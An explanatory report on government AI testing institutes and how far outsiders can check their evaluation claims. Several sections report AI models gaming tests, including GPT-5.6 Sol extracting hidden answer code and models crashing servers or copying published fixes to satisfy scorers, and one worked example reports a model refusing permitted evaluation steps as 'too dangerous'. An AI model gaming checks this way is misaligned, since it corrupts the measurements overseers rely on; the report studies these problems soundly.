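# Public access to government AI evaluation datasets and tools, and how far outsiders can check what the institutes claim

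## Government AI testing and the parts of an evaluation

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models, chiefly for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The institutes publish part of what they find. A finding is often a short statement that a named model solved a certain share of a set of hacking tasks, or that it trails another model by a certain number of months. Whether an outsider can check the finding depends on what the institute released with it (the test questions, the software that ran them, the records of the runs) and on whether the outsider can run the model.

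### The institutes

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the first in the world with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States founded a counterpart the same month under an executive order from President Biden. It placed the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

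The UK institute grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that year. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), governments do not want to depend on companies' claims about their models or on classified assessments from Washington. State institutes also have access to national security information that the companies lack. Some of that information is secret, so an institute has a reason to keep any test built on it private.

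In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It works on shared testing methods, and in July 2026 completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

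The UK and US institutes have changed their names since their older reports, and the Network has also changed its name. On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes an order President Trump signed in late September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".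 That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but had dropped that name by February 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives both its old and new names.

Most testing of unreleased models depends on the developer's consent. The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which share models with it before release, but it has no power to impose decisions on them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists voluntary agreements with developers among the US center's duties, along with unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center receives $10 million a year, about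 an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It stopped publishing its model assessments in 2026, though it still issues guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

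### Taking a test apart

An evaluation is a test of an AI model under stated conditions. It consists of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a way of scoring the result. The term "benchmark" is narrower and means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Usage varies, and the Network applies "evaluation" to the set of tasks alone. In January 2026, CAISI wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

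Two invented examples, a chemistry question and a task for an agent, show the parts of an evaluation. An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing commands and reading the results.

| Part | Chemistry question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A chemist dilutes hydrochloric acid of 0.1 mol per litre tenfold. What is the pH? | Starting as an ordinary user on a practice server, read a file that only the administrator may open |
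| Target answer | 2 | A random string stored in that file |
| Prompt | The question, plus "put only a number on the last line" | The goal, the server's address and the rules |
| Scaffold | None: one message, one reply | Software that sends the model's commands to the server and returns the output |
| Token budget | 4,000 | 2 million |
| Scorer | A rule that reads the last line | A rule that compares the submitted string with the stored one |
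| Model version and settings | Exact version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort | The same, and whether the developer's safeguards are on |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |
| Transcript | Prompt, reasoning and reply | Every message, command and output |
| Aggregate score | Share of correct answers over all questions and runs | Share of successful attempts over all tasks |

A change in almost any row can change the score. If the rule for the chemistry question accepts only the character "2", a model that writes "2.0" fails even though its chemistry is right. Many questions have no answer that a simple rule can recognise, so evaluators often use a second model to score the responses with a written marking guide. Because the second model can also make mistakes, the Network advises evaluators to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample.

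The settings used in an evaluation can affect its results. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, but answers still vary at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Providers also differ in how much text they let a model take in and how far they compress its parameters, so the same model bought from two companies can perform differently. A model's name alone is therefore not enough to identify what an institute tested.

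Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the token budget caps how many it may use on a task. The cap hardly matters for the chemistry question, but it may decide the outcome of the server task, because an agent that would have found the way in after three million tokens scores zero if the cap is two million. UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such caps changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. Setting the budget is part of elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or training. When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect how the model was tested more than what it can do.

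A correct final answer can also mislead. Suppose the agent submits the right string for the server task. It may have exploited the flaw the task's designer intended, or it may have found the string in a setup script that someone forgot to delete. The scorer marks both as a success, and a reviewer needs the transcript to tell them apart. This problem is common. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave AP a more everyday example, in which an agent books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. Checking only the booking would miss that mistake.

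Then someone has to turn many runs into one number. Suppose a model succeeds at the server task in 30% of its attempts. The mean over ten runs will come out near 30%. Another common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

which for $p=0.3$ and $k=10$ is about 97%. A rule that demands success in more than half of the ten attempts would credit the model about 5% of the time. All of these are honest summaries of the same behaviour. The mean suits a question about typical performance, while pass@k fits an attacker who can try again at little cost.

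The number of tasks also affects how precise a score is. For a score of 50% on 600 questions, with one attempt at each, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/600}$, or about two percentage points. That figure treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. A reader who cares only about those 600 questions needs to know instead how much the score would vary if the model answered them again. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied a more elaborate statistical method to results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

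### What an institute can disclose

An institute might announce that a model solved 60% of a set of 50 tasks that includes the server task. It could publish only a description of the test, saying that experts wrote the tasks, that they involve breaking into practice servers, and that the model had a command line. It could also publish aggregate results, perhaps broken down by level of difficulty, with margins of error and the scores of other models.

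Code means the scaffold, the scorer and the scripts that start a run. Data means the tasks and their target answers, and for the server task it includes a copy of the practice server. Transcripts record what the model received and did in each run, so readers can examine each success and failure individually.

An institute does not have to reach these five levels of disclosure in order. It may release its code and keep its data private, or print excerpts from a few transcripts of a test whose tasks stay private. For example, the data are private for DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had tested roughly 30 models on the benchmark's 600 questions, that accuracy was generally about 50%, and that the best models reached roughly 67%. Outsiders can read those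 scores but cannot see the full set of questions to judge whether experts would agree on the answers.

When an institute announces that a model solved 60% of 50 hacking tasks, it implies that it counted the results correctly. Readers will also assume that another set of runs would give similar results, and probably that the model can break into real servers like those in the test. Each of these claims needs different evidence. Transcripts help outsiders check the count, but they can't show that the practice servers resemble real ones. The question throughout this report is which claims outsiders can check at each level of disclosure.

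### Access to the model

Outsiders also need access to the model, which may be unavailable even when an institute publishes every part of a test. Access is easiest with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in this form on 16 June 2026, and both CAISI and UK AISI tested it. A faulty installation may weaken a model without any obvious sign, so the Network recommends a small trial run first to see whether the results broadly agree with published scores.

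Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and according to CEPA, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. The institute published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability within a week. At that point, nobody without access to Mythos could have rerun the test, even with all the code and data. Transcripts would still have been useful, since a reader can check the scoring of a recorded run without access to the model.

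Many models fall between these cases. When a company sells access to a closed model, outsiders can put questions to it, but the company controls the version and the safeguards, so the institute may have tested something different. UK AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used a snapshot from before its release. A British minister promised in February 2025 that the institute would test models "open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025), so its reports differ widely in how far outsiders can check them.

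### Running a test again

Reproduction means running the same test again with the same materials to see whether the result is the same. For the chemistry benchmark, this requires the original questions, prompt, scorer and settings, and the same version of the model. In a replication, someone investigates the same question with new materials, such as a new set of problems on acids and dilution, and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

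A failed reproduction suggests a mistake, ordinary variation between runs, or a difference in set-up that the original report left out. A successful reproduction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it repeats any fault in the materials. For example, a scorer that wrongly rejects "2.0" will do so again. Replication can expose such a fault if the second team does not copy it. But the cause of a failed replication is harder to find, because the new problems may be more difficult or the model may have been exposed to the old ones before.

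That last possibility is contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated model can answer "2" from memory without being able to work out the pH of any other dilution. Its score then overstates its skill, and reproducing the evaluation gives the same inflated score.

The usual defence is a held-out test, which evaluators keep private so that developers do not train on it. Max Fenkell of Scale said the company held back the DualChem data because models overfit to widely distributed tests and it wanted questions that no model had seen. NIST started a wider programme on the same principle in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on blind data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). This secrecy protects scores from contamination but also prevents outsiders from reproducing them. Outsiders who can run the model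 can still attempt a replication with their own questions.

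## What a description of a test leaves open

When an institute keeps its tasks private, outsiders may have only a description of them, like the one imagined earlier for the 50 hacking tasks. Many different tests fit that description, and the same model could score quite differently on them.

A description can fit many tests, but the institute ran only one of them and reported one score. If the model would score nearly the same on all of them, an outsider could write another test to the same description, run the model on it and compare the scores. But if the model's scores would vary a lot, a different score might mean that the institute made a mistake or only that the two tests differ, and a similar score might be luck. Adding detail to the description reduces the number of tests that fit it, but to reduce that number to one, the institute would have to include the tasks, the answers and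 the code, which would mean publishing the test itself.

The argument therefore depends on how much scores vary between tests that fit the same description. They vary noticeably even when evaluators start from the same public questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that people who use the same benchmark name may be running different versions of it, or running it differently. Its main example is GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. Four popular software libraries run those questions with different prompts and temperatures, and one model's results ranged from 74% to 80% across configurations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that one model scored 90% on a multiple-choice bias benchmark and 99% on the same questions without the answer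 options. An institute with either result could truthfully say it had tested the model on a standard bias benchmark.

### Errors in the answer key

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

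With errors on that scale, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the original set if each error had made the scorer reject the right answer. The real ceiling was probably higher, because a solver can sometimes guess what a faulty problem was meant to ask. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog and a weaker source than Epoch AI itself, says that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. If that is right, the old results ranked the models fairly well but were a poor measure of how good any of them was at mathematics.

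Few evaluators describe a test as thoroughly as Epoch AI describes this one. It publishes the full prompt, the limit of a million tokens per problem, the 30-second cap on each piece of code and the version numbers of the mathematical libraries available to the model. A reader still couldn't learn from these details that four in ten problems needed correcting. Epoch AI also says that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but this was already true of the version with the faulty problems.

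### Scorers that reject correct work

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that test whether a model can repair real software. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the repair. The scorer then checks the model's changes with automatic tests that the model never sees. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

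By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit OpenAI published in February, examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks and found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In about 49 tasks, the tests required details that the model had no way to determine. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a working fix under any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the task description had left out. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

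The figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and tasks with faulty tests are bound to collect in such a sample. The arithmetic for the full set is

$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82, \qquad \frac{82}{500} \approx 16\%.$$

That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Their scorers evidently accept at least one working repair, because o3 kept passing those tasks, but they might also accept a bad one.

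If the 82 flawed tasks were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, just above the best model's 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while contamination raised them, and a reader with only the final percentage could not have separated the two effects.

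OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while software engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The two groups looked at the same material and reached different counts, so the 30% estimate depends partly on judgement.

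The two groups disagreed most about tests that are too lenient, which let a model pass with an incomplete repair. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken isn't enough to correct a published score. That would require scoring the model again without those tasks.

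Because the tasks are public, others could also examine them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the entire set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

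### Elicitation and the choice of tasks

A test can have a perfect answer key and a fair scorer and still understate a model. UK AISI's work on token budgets shows by how much. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget $B$ added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

$$s(B) \approx a + b\log_2 B.$$

The relation cannot hold indefinitely, since no success rate exceeds 100%, but within its range the score depends on the token budget. Raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million doubles it a little over four times, which adds slightly more than $4b$ to the score. About 8% of the narrow tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only at higher budgets.

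The token budget also changed the trend. AISI tracks how long a cyber task the best models can manage, measured by the time a person would need. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, that length doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. A statement that capability "doubles every few months on our cyber tasks" would fit the first trend but not the second. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version on some agent tasks.

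Refusals can spoil elicitation too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of UK AISI and CAISI, describes this in one of its worked examples. A model made ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, a public benchmark, and scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that in several cases the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of the refusals, so they built an AI-based tool to find the rest. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model was bad at hacking, when it was partly unwilling. That matters for a safety assessment because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes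 a similar exercise at UK AISI, where staff went through 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty use of tools.

The choice of tasks also affects the result, even when every task is sound. In the budget study that The Decoder reported, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, despite the steep overall trend. An evaluator whose set happened to contain many such tasks would find little or no progress, and could still accurately describe the set as cyber tasks by experts. Readers can't tell which tasks were used from a benchmark's name either. CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark about exploiting known software flaws, mixes some of the public tasks with others of its own. CAISI's published analysis covers 15 tasks, so replacing one that a model always solves with one that it never solves lowers the score by nearly seven percentage points.

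### Runs in which the model cheated

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model reaches the goal by a route that they did not intend or had forbidden. METR faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and tried to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model broke the rules or exploited bugs in the test more often than any public model METR had run with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

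| Treatment of a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model, tasks and runs. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test. Discarding the cheating runs was not a neutral compromise, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

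METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. If METR had published only the figure from its usual rule, readers would have seen an ordinary result with a rather wide margin of error. They learned how fragile that result was because METR examined the runs and reported all three figures.

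CAISI searched old transcripts of its own tests and found that some models had cheated. In a write-up on NIST's website in December 2025, it defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works in practice. Some models found published solutions on the internet. Others satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task, for instance by crashing a server when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in it. CAISI used an AI tool to flag suspicious runs, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating.

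On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating produced successes in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs, too few to change most comparisons between models. On the private version of CVE-Bench, the figure was 4.8%. If a model had a reported success rate of 20% there and cheated at that rate, its success rate without cheating would be about 15%. NIST gives all these percentages as lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases. The transcripts exposed a problem in one benchmark and gave CAISI grounds for more confidence in the others.

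CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, which lets a model look up the real fix, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which was right, and CAISI noticed the difference only because the others had posted their transcripts. Until then, two groups could have compared scores on "SWE-bench Verified" without knowing that they had tested under different conditions.

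### From private benchmarks to government tests

Most of these are not government tests. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath come from companies, academics and a research organisation, and METR is a non-profit. Their error rates can't be used to estimate the rate in an institute's private tests. For example, a hacking task that ends with a random string has a much clearer right answer than a software repair, so its scorer is less likely to reject correct work.

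The general problem also applies to the institutes' tests, because they are built from the same parts. CAISI has used SWE-bench Verified. It also relies on automatic scorers, and anyone who writes a task for one has to foresee both the correct answers and the shortcuts. The examples from government work (AISI's token budgets, the refusals in its transcripts, the crashed servers at CAISI) are similar, in that specialists made the tests and found the problems by changing the settings or reading the runs.

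### Replies to the argument

But FrontierMath is also evidence that whoever holds a private dataset can audit it thoroughly. Nearly all its problems are private, yet Epoch AI found the errors, fixed them and published the count. OpenAI says that AI models can now help find faults that were previously too costly to look for on a large scale. An institute could audit its own tests in the same way without showing them to anyone.

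Outsiders still depend on the holder of a private test to find its errors. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and corrected it nineteen months later, and outsiders could not have found most of the errors in the meantime. They cannot check the corrections either, because only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. The holder also decides what to disclose. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and that many contributors had not known about it. A reader judging an OpenAI model's score would have wanted to know about that involvement, though it is not evidence against the mathematics.

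A second reply is that the institutes have expertise and reputations to lose. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result. CAISI published its own mistakes when it could have corrected them quietly. An institute that does such things is much less likely to publish a number carelessly, and readers have good reason to prefer its figures to a developer's unsupported claim.

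But experts also built the tests that turned out to be faulty. Three engineers had checked each task in SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath. AISI claims only that no model has cheated undetected in its published results "to the best of our knowledge", and it expects detection to become harder as models improve. Fear for one's reputation is also a weaker safeguard when nobody else can discover the mistake. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks anyone could inspect, lasted about five months. A similar mistake about private tasks would become public only if the holder looked for it and chose to report it.

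Expert evaluators aren't necessarily independent, either. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the staff were checking for confidential information and that their review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It therefore warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The institutes also depend on developers for early access, so readers of their reports would want to know whether a developer had any similar right.

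The third reply is that people accept unemployment and inflation figures without seeing the survey forms, and nobody thinks them foolish for it. If it were reasonable to believe only figures whose data were fully public, people could reasonably believe hardly any official figures. This example shows that people can be justified in accepting a figure they cannot check themselves, so the argument from descriptions cannot prove that an institute's result is wrong or that readers should ignore it.

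There are other reasons to trust those statistics, however. Statistical offices publish long series using settled methods and announce their revisions. Approved researchers can often study the confidential records under supervision, and economists can compare an employment survey with payroll or tax data. A private AI evaluation may have none of these safeguards. The model may be unavailable within a year, there may be no second source to compare the results with, and the methods are still changing. For example, when AISI raised the token budget, its estimate of how fast the best models were improving at cyber tasks became about 60% steeper.

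## Reading an evaluation report against the published norms

Readers who cannot see an institute's tasks can still check its report against what evaluators think a report should contain. The institutes have written several documents on this, all of them advisory. Britain and the United States also have general rules on government code, data and analysis. Some of these rules bind the institutes, but the exemptions are wide enough to cover most sensitive tests.

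### What the institutes advise evaluators to publish

The most direct statement is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post that the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote for the website of a government department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). It asks evaluators to give at least:

- the intent of the test and the contexts of use it applies to
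- the methodology, meaning what they measured and how
- the model or system they tested, with its settings
- caveats and limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest.

Beyond this minimum, evaluators should be as transparent as possible, in proportion to the system's likely impact and risk. The post makes exceptions for dangerous content, attack methods and questions that developers might train on. If a second model did the scoring, evaluators should give its version and prompt, and say how far people checked its scores. They should also say when they created the dataset, because the correct answer to a question such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" depends on the year.

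ISED wants almost every score to come with a confidence interval. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Those figures match the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. For $n$ questions, a share $\hat p$ of correct answers and $z=1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

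According to the post, a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. But overlap is only a rough guide. Suppose the rival scored 91, with an interval of about 84% to 95%, which still overlaps with the first, and was right on all eight questions where the two models' results differed. If the models were equally good, the probability that either one would be right on all eight is $2\times(1/2)^8$, or less than 1%. A reader needs both models' results for each question to do this calculation.

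The Network reached a broader and vaguer agreement. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately and explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. But they left open what information evaluators should share. In February 2026 NIST called this consensus "preliminary" and said it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

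The Network's guidance of July 2026 is much more detailed. Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts and the settings, and document whether safeguards were on. They should also report uncertainty and reasoning effort alongside their results. But the Network asks them only to retain the full logs of each run, so an institute could follow the guidance without letting any outsider see those logs.

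The guidance also leaves out much of what the institutes do. It covers automated tests of models, but not tests of agents, safeguards or human uplift, or how to interpret results. The Network says many of the practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for details.

The Network advises evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the tasks they use for the final result, which makes published scores less precise because fewer tasks are left for the final test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With a set of 50 hacking tasks, that leaves 10 to 15 for the final test, and a score of 9 out of 15 has an interval of roughly 36% to 80%. An institute that reports on all 50 will have a narrower interval, but readers need to know whether it tuned its prompts on them.

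### NIST's draft and the report templates

The American document, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released it on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March and said adoption was voluntary. In July the Network's guidance still linked to that first draft, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses the draft's three practices for results: analysing uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns that giving a model internet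 access can undermine a benchmark. Readers also need to know whether an interval covers only the questions used or similar ones too, because the two need different calculations, as Executive Gov reports from NIST's AI 800-3.

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, transcripts showed that the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores could not reveal. The researchers also asked for the variation between runs on each task, because a confidence interval around an average success rate of 70% does not show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably.

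CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. ISED links to it and expects evaluators to use such templates more, but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. The Network's members agreed that templates help, but not on how flexible they should be. In July 2026 NIST released separate draft templates for public documentation about AI, with comments due by 16 September. Its draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST). None of these documents requires an institute to publish anything.

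### Public-sector rules on code, data and analysis

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so general rules for government departments apply to both.

| Rule | What it asks for | Force | What can stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Service Standard and Technology Code of Practice | Open publication of new source code | Government policy, which officials apply when they review services or approve spending | Credentials, fraud detection, unreleased policy, and other code with a convincing reason |
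| UK Aqua Book (2015) | Repeatable analysis, independent checks, honest treatment of uncertainty | Treasury guidance | Everything: it concerns quality, not publication |
| US OPEN Government Data Act (2019) | Public data in open, machine-readable formats | Federal law | Data that freedom of information law lets agencies withhold |
| US SHARE IT Act (2024) | Sharing of custom-built code between agencies | Federal law | Classified code, code for national security systems, and code exempt under freedom of information law |
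| US order on "gold standard science" (2025) | Publication of the data, models and source code behind influential scientific information | Presidential instruction, which outsiders cannot enforce in court | Material that law or policy protects for national security, privacy or business confidentiality |

The British open-code rules would require less disclosure than their names suggest. The Service Standard covers digital services such as online applications, and a test of a hacking agent hardly counts as one. The Technology Code of Practice is broader, but the open-code rules apply to software rather than data. An institute could comply fully by publishing its scaffold and scorer while keeping every task private.

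The Aqua Book comes closer to what a sceptical reader wants, because it calls for the same inputs to produce the same outputs and for someone other than the analyst to check the work. But that person can be a colleague in government, so the institute can meet the standard without showing outsiders anything.

American law is firmer, but the SHARE IT Act mainly benefits other agencies. The public gets descriptions of the code, but not necessarily the code itself. Under the OPEN Government Data Act, CAISI could probably keep a benchmark about exploiting software flaws private on security grounds. Withholding harmless mathematics questions only to prevent contamination would be harder to justify, because no exemption in the freedom of information law mentions that risk. If an outside partner wrote the questions, CAISI might argue that they are commercially confidential.

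The 2025 science order, which President Trump signed in May, could have the broadest reach. It covers scientific information that an agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation seems like a reasonable candidate because NIST presented it as a warning to application developers and consumers as well as the government. But the agency decides which information meets that standard.

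The strongest requirement for reproducibility applies to companies. The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity. Developers choose whether to sign the code, and it does not govern what the institutes publish about their own tests.

### Two evaluations on one checklist

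The table condenses the guidance into ten items to look for. "Disclosed" means the reader gets the specific information, "described" means the reader gets only a general account, and "absent" means the reader gets neither.

The first column of results covers NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. The second column covers the opening summary of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose first edition appeared in December 2025 and described two years of testing. These are the versions most readers see. Both institutes also published longer accounts, so a detail missing from these versions was not necessarily withheld.

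| Item | CAISI on DeepSeek (announcement) | UK AISI on trends (summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Disclosed: compare US and Chinese models, as the president's AI plan asked | Disclosed: show trends to government, industry and the public |
| Names of benchmarks, and which are public | Described: 19 benchmarks, some private | Described: subjects and levels of difficulty |
| Numbers of tasks and runs | Absent | Absent |
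| Scoring, and human checks on it | Absent | Absent |
| Models | Disclosed: seven named, though not the size of gpt-oss | Absent: headline results without model names |
| Settings, tools, budgets and safeguards | Absent | Absent |
| Uncertainty | Absent | Absent |
| Limits of the findings | Described: one finding came from a simulated environment | Described: some tests took place in controlled environments |
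| Evaluator's interests | Described: CAISI's duties to industry and to American leadership in AI | Absent |
| Results for each task, or transcripts | Absent | Absent |

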